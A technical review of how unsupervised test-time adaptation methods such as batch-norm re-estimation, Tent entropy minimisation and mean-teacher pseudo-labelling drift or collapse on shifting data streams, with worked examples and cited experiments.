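# Failure modes of unsupervised test-time adaptation on non-stationary data

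## How a deployed model can update itself without labels

Test-time adaptation (TTA) is a family of methods for updating a trained machine-learning model during deployment using unlabelled inputs, meaning inputs that come without correct answers. An algorithm adjusts some of the model's parameters using only these inputs and the model's predictions on them. The methods come mostly from computer vision, where a change of weather, camera or hospital scanner can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. Xiao and Snoek (2024), in *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, date the start of the current research to around 2020. TTA can recover some of the lost accuracy, but it can also leave a model less accurate than it would have been without updates.

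### A camera in fog

A car's camera might use an image model that learned to recognise vehicles, pedestrians and signs from hand-labelled photographs taken in clear weather. When the car drives into fog, the objects are the same, but edges soften, colours fade and contrast drops, and the model makes more mistakes. Researchers call a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it receives in use a distribution shift.

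The training data follow one joint distribution p(x, y) over inputs x and their correct labels y, and the deployment data follow another. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct label for any given input stays the same. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) uses clear-weather driving and fog as its example. In label shift, the mix of classes changes, as when a screening model moves to a region where the disease is common. In concept shift, the correct label for the same input changes. The paper's example is a road surface whose features meant "safe" when dry and mean "unsafe" when wet.

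Most TTA methods are designed to handle covariate shift. They cannot correct for pure concept shift, because the distribution of inputs stays the same and the unlabelled data therefore contain no evidence of the change.

The car's engineers have three options. They can deploy the source model, which is the model produced by training on labelled data, and leave it unchanged in use as a frozen model. A frozen model does badly in fog, but it behaves as it did in testing. They can also retrain offline by collecting foggy images, paying people to label them, and then training, testing and releasing a new version. This gives the model real supervision but doesn't help the car that is in the fog now. Or they can let the model adapt while the car is driving.

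*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) gives three practical reasons for adapting. A company may distribute a model without its training data because of bandwidth, privacy or profit. Reprocessing that data during use may take too much computation. The model may also be too inaccurate for its purpose without adaptation.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, He and Tan, 2023) classifies adaptation methods by how the test data arrive. If a whole unlabelled dataset is available at once, the algorithm can go through it many times before the model makes any predictions. If inputs come in small batches, the algorithm can restart from the source model for each batch. In online adaptation, batches arrive one after another, the algorithm sees each batch once, and the changes it makes to the model carry over to later batches.

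The car needs online adaptation on a non-stationary stream, a sequence of inputs whose distribution changes over time, such as from clear road to fog, tunnel, rain and back to clear road. The algorithm receives no signal when the fog begins or ends. Maharana and colleagues call this setting continual test-time adaptation and note that the algorithm often has time for only one forward and one backward pass through the network per group of inputs.

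### Logits, probabilities and entropy

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of K classes. A neural-network classifier first computes one number per class, the logit, which can be any size. The softmax function turns the logits o₁, …, o_K into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(oᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(oⱼ)

The model's answer is the class with the highest probability. How spread out the probabilities are is a separate matter, and entropy measures it:

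H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

H is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log K, when all K classes are equally probable. With natural logarithms, the maximum for two classes is 0.693. Low entropy means a confident prediction, but the formula does not depend on whether that prediction is correct.

A batch is a group of inputs that the model processes together, typically between one and a few hundred images. To improve a model, an algorithm computes a loss L on a batch, finds the gradient of the loss (how fast it rises as each parameter rises) and moves every parameter a little way downhill. The learning rate η sets the size of the move:

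θ ← θ − η ∇L(x; θ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters being adjusted. In ordinary training, L compares predictions with labels. TTA has no labels, so L can depend only on the inputs and the model. TTA methods differ mostly in what they use instead of a label-based loss, and the simplest uses no loss.

### Re-estimating batch-normalisation statistics

Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers. Such a layer takes each channel of the network's internal activations (a channel is the map of responses to one learned feature, say a certain kind of edge), subtracts the channel's mean μ, divides by its standard deviation σ, and then applies a learned scale γ and shift β:

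z′ = γ (z − μ)/σ + β

During training, a batch normalization layer computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its activations from the current batch. In deployment, it normally uses fixed values accumulated over the whole training set. Fog lowers image contrast, which changes the mean and spread of the activations. The stored μ and σ then no longer centre or scale them properly, and every later layer receives inputs outside the range it was trained on.

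The remedy is to measure μ and σ again on the foggy images. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, blend the stored source statistics (subscript s) with statistics from n test images (subscript t):

μ = N/(N+n) · μₛ + n/(N+n) · μₜ

σ² = N/(N+n) · σₛ² + n/(N+n) · σₜ²

N acts as a count of imaginary training images added to the test sample. With N = 16 and n = 8 test images, the test images contribute a third of the estimate. A very large N effectively restores the frozen model, while N = 0 discards the training statistics. Schneider and colleagues suggest an N between 8 and 128 when fewer than 32 test images are available, because a mean and variance computed from a handful of images are noisy.

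ImageNet-C remains a standard test in the field. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built it by applying 15 kinds of synthetic corruption, including fog, blur, noise and JPEG artefacts, to the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 object classes. Each corruption is applied at five levels of severity. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, misclassifies 23.9% of the clean images and about 61% of the corrupted ones.

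Schneider and colleagues raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 50.7% by re-estimating its batch normalization statistics from all 50,000 images of each corruption. With only eight images at a time, accuracy rose to 48.6%. All 25 pretrained networks they tried improved. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) independently got a similar result in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, reaching 48.7% with about 32 images.

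Re-estimation does not help every network. Schneider and colleagues also tested it on networks first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images. On their error scale, where AlexNet scores 100, it barely changed one network's score, from 51.7 to 51.6, and made a larger network worse, from 45.7 to 47.3. The method also requires batch-normalisation layers. Vision transformers, now a common design, mostly use layer normalisation, which computes the mean and variance separately for each input. Maharana and colleagues point out that this leaves no batch statistics to correct.

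None of this uses the model's predictions. In the form that Schneider and colleagues use, each estimate starts again from the stored source statistics, so a bad batch does not affect later estimates. Some other versions keep a running average of the statistics across batches, so the effect of a bad batch fades gradually.

### Tent: making predictions more confident

Entropy minimisation means training a model to make its own predictions more confident. Tent, short for "test entropy", applied it during deployment as the only loss. Its procedure for a stream of batches is short:

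1. Discard the stored normalisation statistics and compute μ and σ from the current batch.
2. Run the batch through the network and output the predictions.
3. Average the entropy H of those predictions over the batch.
4. Compute the gradient of that average with respect to the scale γ and shift β of every normalisation layer, and take one step downhill:

γ ← γ − η ∂H/∂γ and β ← β − η ∂H/∂β

5. Keep the new γ and β for the next batch.

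The model predicts on each batch before updating on it, so a batch benefits only from the updates made on earlier batches. An implementation has to subtract the entropy gradient, because adding it would increase entropy. The diagram in the Tent paper nevertheless shows a plus sign in both updates, and Maharana and colleagues also use a plus when they describe Tent, although their general update rule correctly has a minus.

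Wang and colleagues deliberately limited Tent to updating the scales and shifts, γ and β, which make up less than 1% of the model's parameters. When they let it update every parameter, it never improved on the frozen model. They used batches because the loss for a single image has a trivial solution, which is to put all the probability on the class that is already most probable. Sharing γ and β across a batch was meant to prevent this.

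The case for raising a model's confidence to improve its accuracy was empirical. On CIFAR-100-C, a set of small corrupted images in 100 classes, predictions with lower entropy had lower error rates, and heavier corruption went with higher entropy. Since corruption such as fog makes the model both less confident and less accurate, one might hope that restoring its confidence would also restore its accuracy. The evidence for this is weaker. Entropy and loss mostly fell together in the Tent experiments, but the rank correlation between the two changes was only 0.22, so the size of the drop in entropy was a poor guide to how much the model had improved.

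In 2020 Tent reached 44.0% error on ImageNet-C, compared with 49.9% for re-estimated statistics alone and 50.2% for a leading method that trained the network on adversarial noise beforehand. Tent needed one gradient step per batch and no change to training. The Tent paper also reports that the method made a digit classifier worse. The classifier had trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Tent raised its error on SVHN's photographed house numbers from 71.3% to 79.8%. Tent also did not help on two test sets whose shift came from collecting new photographs rather than from synthetic corruption.

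Entropy minimisation spread anyway, and six years later Kang and Guo (2026), in *CAMA*, still describe it as the most common objective in the field.

### One entropy step by hand

Suppose a foggy image reaches a model with two classes, car and truck, and the softmax gives p = (0.6, 0.4). The entropy is

H = −(0.6 × log 0.6 + 0.4 × log 0.4) = 0.673

which is close to the maximum of 0.693. The gradient of H on the logit of class i is

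∂H/∂oᵢ = pᵢ (−H − log pᵢ)

and *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the full derivation from the softmax. For the car logit this comes to 0.6 × (−0.673 + 0.511) = −0.097. For the truck logit it is +0.097. Descent subtracts the gradient, so the car logit goes up and the truck logit goes down. With a learning rate of 1 applied directly to the logits, the probability of "car" rises from 0.600 to 0.646 and the entropy falls to 0.650. The objective has done its job.

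That calculation does not use the true label. Supervised training usually minimises cross-entropy, −log p for the correct class, whose gradient on the car logit is −0.4 if the object is a car and +0.6 if it is a truck. The direction of the supervised step therefore depends on the true label, whereas the entropy step raises the probability of "car" in both cases. If the object is a car, the entropy step lowers the cross-entropy loss from 0.511 to 0.437. If it is a truck, the step makes the model more confident in a wrong answer and raises the loss from 0.916 to 1.038.

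Kang and Guo prove that, with any number of classes, an entropy-minimization step raises the leading logit the most. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) states that, with two classes, swapping the probabilities leaves the entropy unchanged. A model that is 90% sure of "car" therefore has the same loss as one that is 90% sure of "truck", so the loss gives no basis for choosing between them. In the two-class case, the step's effect on the logits is zero at 50–50, largest when the leading class has about 82% of the probability, and small again near certainty.

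Tent can correct mistakes only through the parameters γ and β, which all images share. If the update step acted on each image's logits separately, the leading class would always stay in the lead. Updates driven by images the model already classifies correctly may move an ambiguous image to the right class, but they may also move a correctly classified image to the wrong one. Whether accuracy rises or falls depends on how many of the predictions in the batch were right to begin with.

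### Pseudo-labels, teachers and students

A pseudo-label is a model's own prediction used as if it were the true label. In the simplest version the algorithm takes the most probable class, ŷ, and trains the model on it with the ordinary supervised loss:

θ ← θ − η ∇(−log p(ŷ | x; θ))

For the foggy image above, ŷ is "car" and the gradient on the car logit is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, so the update has the same direction as the entropy step and is about four times as large. Liang and colleagues write the general objective with a weight on each sample and leave open how to measure the distance between prediction and pseudo-label. A method can therefore deal with unreliable pseudo-labels by improving them, giving the doubtful ones less weight, or choosing a distance that tolerates errors.

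In the Tent experiments, the frozen model had 40.8% error on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity. Re-estimating the normalization statistics alone reduced the error to 17.3%, pseudo-labelling with a confidence threshold to 15.7%, and Tent to 14.3%. Most of the improvement came from re-estimating the statistics.

One way to get better pseudo-labels is to have a steadier model produce them. Teacher–student methods keep two copies of the network and train the student on the teacher's predictions. The version that most TTA methods use comes from *Mean teachers are better role models* (Tarvainen and Valpola, 2017), in which the teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's recent weights. Working on semi-supervised learning, where only a small part of the training data has labels, Tarvainen and Valpola found that this teacher usually predicts better than the student and so makes a good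 source of targets.

Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, brought this teacher to deployment in a method called CoTTA. Both copies start from the source model. For each batch the teacher produces probabilities p′ and the student produces p. The student takes a step to reduce the cross-entropy between them:

L = −Σ p′ᵢ log pᵢ, then θ ← θ − η ∇L

Then the teacher's weights θ′ move slightly towards the student's:

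θ′ ← α θ′ + (1 − α) θ

In CoTTA, the teacher's prediction is also the system's output. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the student's logit i is pᵢ − p′ᵢ, where p is the student's prediction and p′ is the teacher's, so the student changes only where the two disagree. The student and teacher start out identical, so the first disagreement usually comes from showing one of them an altered version of the image, such as one that is flipped or has different colours.

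The smoothing factor α is commonly 0.999, which moves the teacher a thousandth of the way to the student at each update. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) unrolls the recursion and shows that after n updates the source weights' direct contribution to the teacher is scaled by αⁿ. At 0.999, that factor falls to a half after about 693 updates, or some 44,000 images in batches of 64, which a car camera produces in under an hour.

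The averaging helps over sequences of moderate length. Wang and colleagues ran a CIFAR-10 classifier through 15 corruptions in a row without resetting it to the source model. Tent averaged 20.7% error over the sequence, and training from the moving-average teacher lowered this to 18.3%. The full CoTTA method, which also averages the teacher's predictions over altered copies of an image and repeatedly resets a few weights to their source values, reached 16.2%.

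When Tarvainen and Valpola introduced the mean teacher, the student also trained on some true labels, which could correct for a bad teacher. A deployed student has no labels to correct for errors in its teacher, which is an average of the student's own past weights.

### Two things people mean by "collapse"

The literature uses "model collapse" for two different events. Sójka and colleagues use it when the adapted model's accuracy falls below that of the frozen source model, which this report calls "collapse". *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues, 2026) uses it when the model outputs only one or a few classes whatever the input. This report calls that "class collapse", and also applies the term when nearly all inputs are assigned to those classes.

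Nielen and colleagues tested a source model on the heaviest fog in ImageNet-C. Before any adaptation, it labelled 25.5% of the images "geyser", presumably because fog looks a bit like steam, though only 0.2% were geysers. After entropy minimisation, it labelled 99.3% of them "geyser", so its accuracy must have been below 1%.

But a model can get worse while still using all its classes. In the CoTTA experiments, Wang and colleagues took a network that labels every pixel of a street scene, trained it on clear-weather images and ran it on photographs of real fog. They measured how well the predicted regions overlapped with the true ones, averaged over the classes (mean intersection-over-union). The frozen network scored 69.1, and re-estimating its batch-normalisation statistics lowered the score to 62.3. Re-estimation also lowered the score in rain, in snow and at night. A network that labelled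 every pixel as road could not score anywhere near 62, so the adapted network was still doing the task.

They attribute the result partly to the network, a transformer with a single batch-normalisation layer. The result is still awkward because re-estimation is the mildest of these updates and had seemed to bring an improvement with almost no downside on ImageNet-C, where the fog is synthetic.

A model can also fail without meeting the definition of collapse above. Suppose 95% of frames from a camera at a depot gate show an empty road, and a frozen model has 90% accuracy. If adaptation drives the model to answer "empty road" every time, accuracy rises to 95%, but the model no longer detects pedestrians. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure when the rare class is the one that matters.

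A skewed output does not prove collapse either. Nielen and colleagues also describe a tumour classifier that was moved to a new hospital, where half of the tissue samples contained tumour. After entropy minimisation, it called every sample normal, which gives 49.6% accuracy. Before adaptation, it had called 85% of them normal, which is compatible with any accuracy between about 35% and 65%. The model had become useless because it gave every sample the same label, but we cannot tell from the class proportions whether its accuracy fell.

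Anyone who logs the model's outputs can see class collapse, but detecting the other failure requires labels, and TTA was used because there were none.

### Names for what goes wrong and for the safeguards

Error accumulation occurs when a model updates on its own wrong signals and becomes worse at producing the next ones. It can lead to either failure. Entropy minimisation and pseudo-labelling are both vulnerable to it because each update changes the predictions that the next update relies on.

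One safeguard is sample filtering, which, before an update, excludes or down-weights inputs that the algorithm flags as unreliable or redundant. Another is parameter restoration, which returns some parameters to their source values while adaptation continues. CoTTA, for example, restores a random 1% of its weights at each step. A third is a reset, which returns all the adapted parameters, or a chosen block of them, to their source values in a single step.

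Other safeguards are outside the model. In a runtime assurance architecture, a trusted monitor can switch control from an untrusted component to a trusted fallback. For an adaptive model, the natural choice is a frozen fallback, which is an unchanging component or action that engineers validated in advance. It takes over when the monitor flags adaptation as unsafe. For the car in fog, the fallback might be the source model or an instruction to slow down. A safety argument, or safety case, presents structured reasoning and evidence that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting.

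## Why self-generated training signals drift and collapse

Errors accumulate in a loop in which a wrong prediction leads to a wrong update and the update makes the model's predictions worse. Researchers broadly agree that TTA fails through this loop, but they give different accounts of what starts it and why it often doesn't start.

### From one wrong prediction to the next

Suppose a classifier for cars and trucks has one adjustable parameter, b, which starts at zero and is added to the gap between the car and truck logits for every image. If the gap is g and the probability of "car" is p, the gradient of the entropy with respect to b is −g p(1 − p).

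Suppose the 60–40 image from earlier shows a truck. The gap is log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 and the gradient is −0.097, so one step with a learning rate of 1 raises b to 0.097. The next image is also a truck. The source model would have narrowly got it right, with a gap of −0.05 and 51% on "truck", and an entropy step would have lowered b a little. With the new b, the gap is +0.047, so the model answers "car" and the step raises b further. The first error has caused a second, which adds to the shift in b.

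A real network has thousands of shared parameters, and updates from different images partly cancel, but not always enough. *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) notes that small biases can concentrate the training signal on fewer and fewer classes even when the stream is roughly balanced. The paper uses "drift" for a gradual build-up of errors and "collapse" for a rapid one. A moving-average teacher slows this feedback loop but doesn't stop it, because the source model's influence on the teacher decays and, as Sójka and colleagues point out, a degraded teacher produces worse pseudo-labels for the next batch. Majority-vote training, in which a language model learns from its own most common answers, has the same feedback loop.

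Drift can turn into collapse very suddenly. Han, Na and Hwang (2025), in *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, ran a vision transformer through the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C without resetting it. Simple pseudo-labelling had a lower error than the frozen model on each of the first nine. On the tenth, fog, its error jumped to 93.8%, against 57.7% for the frozen model. On the eleventh, a change of brightness, its error was 98.5%, against 26.4% for the frozen model. On the next two its error was 99.9%, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes.

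Tent averaged 51.0% error over the same sequence, compared with 55.8% for the frozen model. But Han and colleagues also show a Tent run that fails on the third corruption, and they say that a low learning rate keeps entropy minimisation from losing performance but limits how well it can adapt.

### Certainty about one class is a perfect score

A model that assigns a probability of 1 to "geyser" for every image has a prediction entropy of zero. This is the lowest possible entropy, and a model that is always certain and correct has the same value. Researchers call the constant prediction a trivial solution.

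Many other solutions also have zero loss. If a model assigns each of 64 images to one of 1,000 classes with complete certainty, the entropy is zero whichever classes it picks, and only one of the 1000⁶⁴ possible assignments is correct. The constant answer is probably common because a few shared parameters can easily produce it. If the last normalisation layer feeds the classifier directly, changing its shift β can raise one class's logit by the same amount for every input. Giving the images varied but wrong labels would require changes that depend on each image's content.

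Han and colleagues note that the entropy gradient vanishes when all classes are equally probable and when one class is certain. (Their printed gradient omits the effect of each logit on the other classes' probabilities, but both cases also hold under the full formula given earlier, pᵢ(−H − log pᵢ).) Gradient descent moves away from equal probabilities, because entropy is highest there, and stops at certainty. Once a model is certain of the same class for every input, the loss provides almost no gradient to change its predictions.

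Kang and Guo quantify the last stage of this process. If every image in a batch has the same leading class, and the average entropy over the batch is L, then the average probability of that class is at least exp(−L). An average entropy of 0.673 guarantees at least 51%, 0.1 guarantees 90% and 0.01 guarantees 99%. The result assumes that all the images already share a leading class, so it describes how class collapse worsens as entropy falls but doesn't explain how the images came to share that class.

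Making the logits larger is a less destructive shortcut, because it can lower the entropy without changing the answer. *ZeroSiam* (2025) identifies this shortcut along with aligning all the logits with one dominant class. Doubling both logits of the 60–40 image keeps the answer "car", raises its probability to 69% and lowers the entropy from 0.673 to 0.617. Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Entropy Enigma* that larger logits are rarely the problem in TTA because the final layer is usually not trained. However, the logits can still grow when that layer is frozen, because the scales γ in earlier layers can enlarge the features that enter it.

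### Two phases of entropy minimisation

It is unclear why entropy minimisation helps at all when such a bad solution is available. Tent minimises entropy because confident predictions are more often correct. Press and colleagues tested how much the correct predictions matter by removing them.

One experiment took ImageNet-C images with Gaussian noise at severity 3, removed every image that the source model had classified correctly (about 45% of the set), and ran Tent on the rest for 1,000 iterations. Accuracy on held-out images with the same noise still rose by 10.50 percentage points, compared with 12.38 when no images were removed. When the experiment removed every image whose true label was among the model's top ten guesses, the gain was still 7.88 points.

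Every initial prediction in this experiment was wrong, yet the predictor improved, so training on wrong predictions doesn't always make a predictor worse. The misclassified images had the same noise as the held-out ones, so the network could still learn something about the noise from them. The errors may also have done less harm because they were spread over 1,000 classes and pulled the shared parameters in many directions, whereas errors that favour one class add up. However, the experiment covers only 1,000 iterations and doesn't show that wrong predictions stay harmless over a longer run.

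For the longer run, Press and colleagues looked at embeddings. An embedding is the vector of numbers that a network computes for an image just before the final layer turns it into logits. They ran Tent on a ResNet-50 for 50,000 iterations on each of many corrupted datasets, taken from ImageNet-C and two similar collections. To keep the classes distinct they restricted the analysis to 16 broad ones, which cover about a fifth of the images, and measured two things:

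- The silhouette score compares how close each embedding is to its own cluster with how close it is to the neighbouring ones. The clusters came from k-means, a standard algorithm that groups nearby points, set to find 16 groups.
- The shift distance is the average distance between the centres of those clusters and the mean embeddings of clean ImageNet images, after pairing each centre with one class so as to make the total distance as small as possible.

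Accuracy rises at first, while the test embeddings form tighter clusters and stay near the embeddings of clean images. Datasets whose clustering improves more also tend to gain more accuracy (a correlation of 0.70). Accuracy later falls as the clusters, though still tight, move away from the clean embeddings, and datasets whose embeddings move further tend to lose more accuracy (a correlation of −0.79). The silhouette score, which measures how well separated the clusters are, rose in more than 98% of cases across both phases, so well-separated clusters don't show that adaptation is still working.

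Press and colleagues defined the phases by whether accuracy was rising or falling. The turning point came at a different iteration for each dataset, so an operator without labels cannot identify it from the iteration count. Calculating the shift distance also requires the training images, which TTA usually doesn't use. Press and colleagues also use the number of predictions that change during adaptation to estimate accuracy without labels.

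Press and colleagues compare entropy minimisation to expectation–maximisation, a clustering algorithm that alternates between assigning points to clusters and moving the cluster centres. The network's forward pass assigns the points, and the gradient step moves the centres. In ordinary clustering the data points stay fixed, but here the gradient step also moves the embeddings. Press and colleagues illustrated this with a toy set of movable points, which settled into the right clusters when the starting centres were well placed. When the centres were shifted, the clustering looked good at first but later mixed points from different classes.

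### A model with two Gaussians

Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, wanted a case simple enough to allow proofs. They define a model as collapsed if some set of classes keeps appearing in the stream while the probability that the model predicts any of them goes to zero. This definition is broader than class collapse because losing a single class is enough. A gate camera's model that stopped detecting pedestrians would count as collapsed even if it could still tell cars from trucks.

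Their model has one-dimensional inputs and two classes. Class 0 follows a Gaussian (a bell curve) with mean μ₀ and class 1 follows one with mean μ₁. The classifier keeps an estimated mean and variance for each class and gives every input to the class under which it is more probable. It starts with the exact values. At each step it labels a batch and moves the estimate for each class a fraction α of the way towards the inputs it has just assigned to that class. (In the CoTTA formula given earlier, α was the fraction kept, so the two run in opposite directions.)

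Hoang and colleagues introduce errors from outside by flipping some correct "class 1" labels to "class 0", so that a fraction εₜ of the inputs labelled 0 at step t actually belong to class 1. They call εₜ the false negative rate, although that term usually means the fraction of class 1 inputs that a classifier misses. The true share of each class, p₀ and p₁, stays fixed.

Let dₜ be the distance from the estimated mean of class 0 (on average) to the true mean of class 1. Theorem 1 bounds how it changes:

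dₜ − dₜ₋₁ ≤ α p₀ ( |μ₀ − μ₁| − dₜ₋₁/(1 − εₜ) )

When the right-hand side is negative, the estimate for class 0 moves towards class 1. Corollary 1 turns this into a condition for collapse, which is that for a sustained period

p₁ ≥ εₜ > 1 − dₜ₋₁/|μ₀ − μ₁|

Suppose the means are 2 apart, each class has half the data, and ε stays at 0.1. Initially d = 2, so the bracket in Theorem 1 is 2 − 2/0.9 = −0.22. With α = 0.05, the first step moves the estimate by 0.0056. The bound gives the actual path as long as the estimate stays on its own side of μ₁, because the only inequality in the proof is then an equality. The movement stops when the bracket reaches zero, at d = 2 × (1 − 0.1) = 1.8. The estimate covers half the remaining distance to that point about every 25 updates and never passes it.

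Full collapse needs much more than that. Hoang and colleagues prove that once the model predicts only class 0, the Gaussian for class 0 spreads to cover all the data. Its mean then lies midway between the classes, at a distance of 1. They also show that the share of inputs labelled 0 is p₀/(1 − ε), which gives the following resting points for different constant error rates:

| Error rate ε | Distance where the mean settles | Share of inputs labelled class 0 |
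|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 56% |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 67% |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 100% |

A constant error rate therefore causes a constant, limited amount of damage. For the model to collapse, ε has to keep rising until it reaches p₁, here 0.5. The inequality in Corollary 1 isn't sufficient for collapse. With ε fixed at 0.1, d stays just above 1.8, so the inequality holds at every step, yet the model never collapses. Hoang and colleagues also state that the error rates are non-decreasing and tend to p₁, and their result depends on this added condition. They claim in their proof that the rise follows from the inequality, but the inequality only raises the minimum that ε must exceed.

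In their simulation, they drew 6,000 samples from two Gaussians with means 0 and 2 and unit variance, fed them in batches of ten, and flipped 10% of the correct class 1 labels at each step. Although the flipping rate stayed the same, ε did rise over time, and the two clusters merged into one. Without the flips, the classifier stayed accurate. The rise probably happens because the two Gaussians overlap. With the exact means, the boundary is at 1 and about 16% of class 1 falls on the wrong side. If the estimated mean of class 0 moves up by 0.2 and the variances stay equal, the boundary moves to 1.1 and the share of class 1 on the wrong side rises to 18%. Those extra errors pull the estimate further up. The theorem treats ε as given, so it leaves out the feedback that makes ε grow.

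A deep network differs from this Gaussian model in several other ways. Its starting classifier is imperfect, and its input distribution changes. Its errors go in both directions and depend on the image (a truck mistaken for a car usually looks like one), whereas Hoang and colleagues flip labels at random. Each class in the Gaussian model has its own mean and variance, but classes in a network share nearly all their parameters, so an update for "car" also affects "truck". Theorem 1 does not give the number of steps after which a real system becomes unsafe.

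The same pattern of failure appears in experiments. Hoang and colleagues ran RoTTA, a teacher–student method, through CIFAR-10-C twenty times in a row. Its error started at 24.6%, passed the frozen model's 43.5% on the seventh round and ended at 70.3%. By then it was labelling most animals "deer" and most vehicles "airplane". Classes with similar features in the source model were the most likely to merge, which is consistent with the role of |μ₀ − μ₁| in the theorem.

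### Bias that exists before the first update

The Gaussian model requires errors that favour one class. Nielen and colleagues argue that the distribution shift produces these errors before adaptation begins. In a well-trained network, each class forms a cluster in its own region of the embedding space. Fog or a new scanner moves some of these clusters across the decision boundary into a neighbouring class's region. Tent usually leaves the final layer unchanged, so the boundary stays fixed while entropy minimisation tightens whatever clusters are on each side. In the earlier tumour example, more than half of the tumour samples had crossed into the "normal" region, and tightening that mixed cluster pulled in the remaining tumour samples.

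Nielen and colleagues compared cases that collapsed with cases that didn't. The classifier in the tumour example had started with 85% of its answers "normal". At another hospital, the same classifier started with 62.8% "normal", and adaptation brought this down to 52.4%, closer to the true figure of 49.8%. Entropy minimisation made the large bias worse but reduced the moderate one. The result at the second hospital shows that it amplifies bias only beyond some threshold, although they describe it simply as amplifying bias. A handful of examples is too few to locate that threshold.

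The one-parameter classifier from the start of this section suggests why there is a threshold. If two images have gaps of +1 and −1, the model is 73% sure of "car" for one and 73% sure of "truck" for the other, and their entropy gradients cancel. If b then drifts up to 0.1, the gaps become 1.1 and −0.9, the pushes on b are +0.206 and −0.185, and b keeps rising. With gaps of +3 and −3, where the model is 95% sure of each image, the same drift produces pushes of +0.128 and −0.143, and b comes back down. The behaviour changes at about 82% confidence, where the entropy gradient is largest. A model that is still fairly sure of most images can therefore correct a small bias, while in a heavily degraded model the same bias grows. Real networks are more complicated, but this fits the observation that mild shifts are usually safe for entropy minimisation and severe ones often aren't.

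Nielen and colleagues also changed the suspected cause directly by reweighting the loss so that each predicted class contributed equally. The reweighted loss reduced the bias on the heavy fog data, where Tent had called nearly everything a geyser. On the hospital data, Tent's accuracy fell to about 50% on many pairs of hospitals, but the reweighted version's accuracy did not fall that low on any pair. This is better evidence than the before-and-after comparison because only the loss changed.

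### Alignment between features and classifier weights

A different account starts from neural collapse, which despite its name is a feature of thorough training. Late in training, the embeddings of each class gather tightly around their class mean, the class means spread out to be as far apart as possible, and each class's weight vector in the final layer comes to point in the same direction as its class mean. Chen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation*, extended this from class averages to single images. For image i with embedding hᵢ and class j with weight vector wⱼ, they measure

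dᵢⱼ = ‖ hᵢ/‖hᵢ‖ − wⱼ/‖wⱼ‖ ‖

which depends only on the angle between the two vectors. They prove that for the correct class this distance should go to zero in the final phase of training, and it fell steadily in the networks they trained.

Corruption undoes the alignment between embeddings and class weight vectors. On ImageNet-C, Chen and colleagues found that misclassified images were far from the weight vector of their true class and much closer to that of the predicted class, and that the difference grew with the severity of noise or snow. Some difference is guaranteed if the weight vectors have equal lengths and there is no bias term, because the class with the highest logit is then the class with the smallest distance. The growth with severity is more informative, because it means that the images most in need of adaptation have the most misleading pseudo-labels, and that an update which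 pulls an embedding towards its predicted class can pull it further from the right one.

Chen and colleagues report that Tent reduced a vision transformer's accuracy from 22.2% to 17.3% on heavy snow and from 26.7% to 19.8% on frost. But on glass blur, where the frozen model also had 22.2%, Tent raised accuracy to 45.5%, so low initial accuracy is not enough to predict failure. The wrong answers may have been concentrated in a few classes under snow and scattered under glass blur, as the bias account would predict, but they do not compare the predicted class proportions.

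Neural collapse also connects this measure to the one Press and colleagues used. If class means and weight vectors point the same way, moving away from the clean class means is nearly the same as losing alignment with the weights. However, the shift distance pairs clusters with classes by proximity alone, without using labels. If the car and truck clusters swapped places exactly, the shift distance would be zero even though every car and truck would be misclassified. The distance to the true class's weights would detect the swap, but computing it requires the true labels.

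The accounts disagree about when adaptation fails. In the two-phase account, adaptation works for a while and fails when it goes on too long, which suggests stopping early. If the outcome depends instead on bias in the source model's predictions, a badly biased model may improve only briefly or not at all, in which case stopping early would not help. Both outcomes are possible in the toy example with misplaced centres. Neither group has shown how much of the failure in long, changing streams comes from each cause.

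### Feedback or distance

All of this evidence is also compatible with a model getting worse simply because many updates move it far from its trained state. Luo, Li and Ghanem (2026), in *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training*, separated the effect of feedback from the effect of distance by breaking the feedback loop. They used language models that write text in chunks and update some of their weights on each chunk, over streams of about 131,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The control models read their own text in the same way but discarded the updates.

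Keeping the updates did serious damage. In a model with 125 million parameters, the loss on separate human-written text rose by 3.01 more than in the control, so the typical probability of the correct next token fell by a further factor of about 20. Hardly any of this damage was visible early in the stream. Luo and colleagues then had a frozen copy of the model write the text while a second copy learned from it. The learner still trained on machine-written text after every chunk, but its updates could no longer affect what it trained on next. This removed 98.3% of the damage in the 125-million-parameter model and 98.8% in a model with 760 million parameters.

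They also measured the effect of single updates by keeping an update in one copy of the model and discarding it in another. Inside the loop, an average update improved prediction of the chunk it came from and worsened prediction of the next human-written passage. The worsening grew from 0.006 at the earliest point they measured to 0.113 at the latest. The Gaussian model needs this kind of rising harm for collapse but doesn't explain it.

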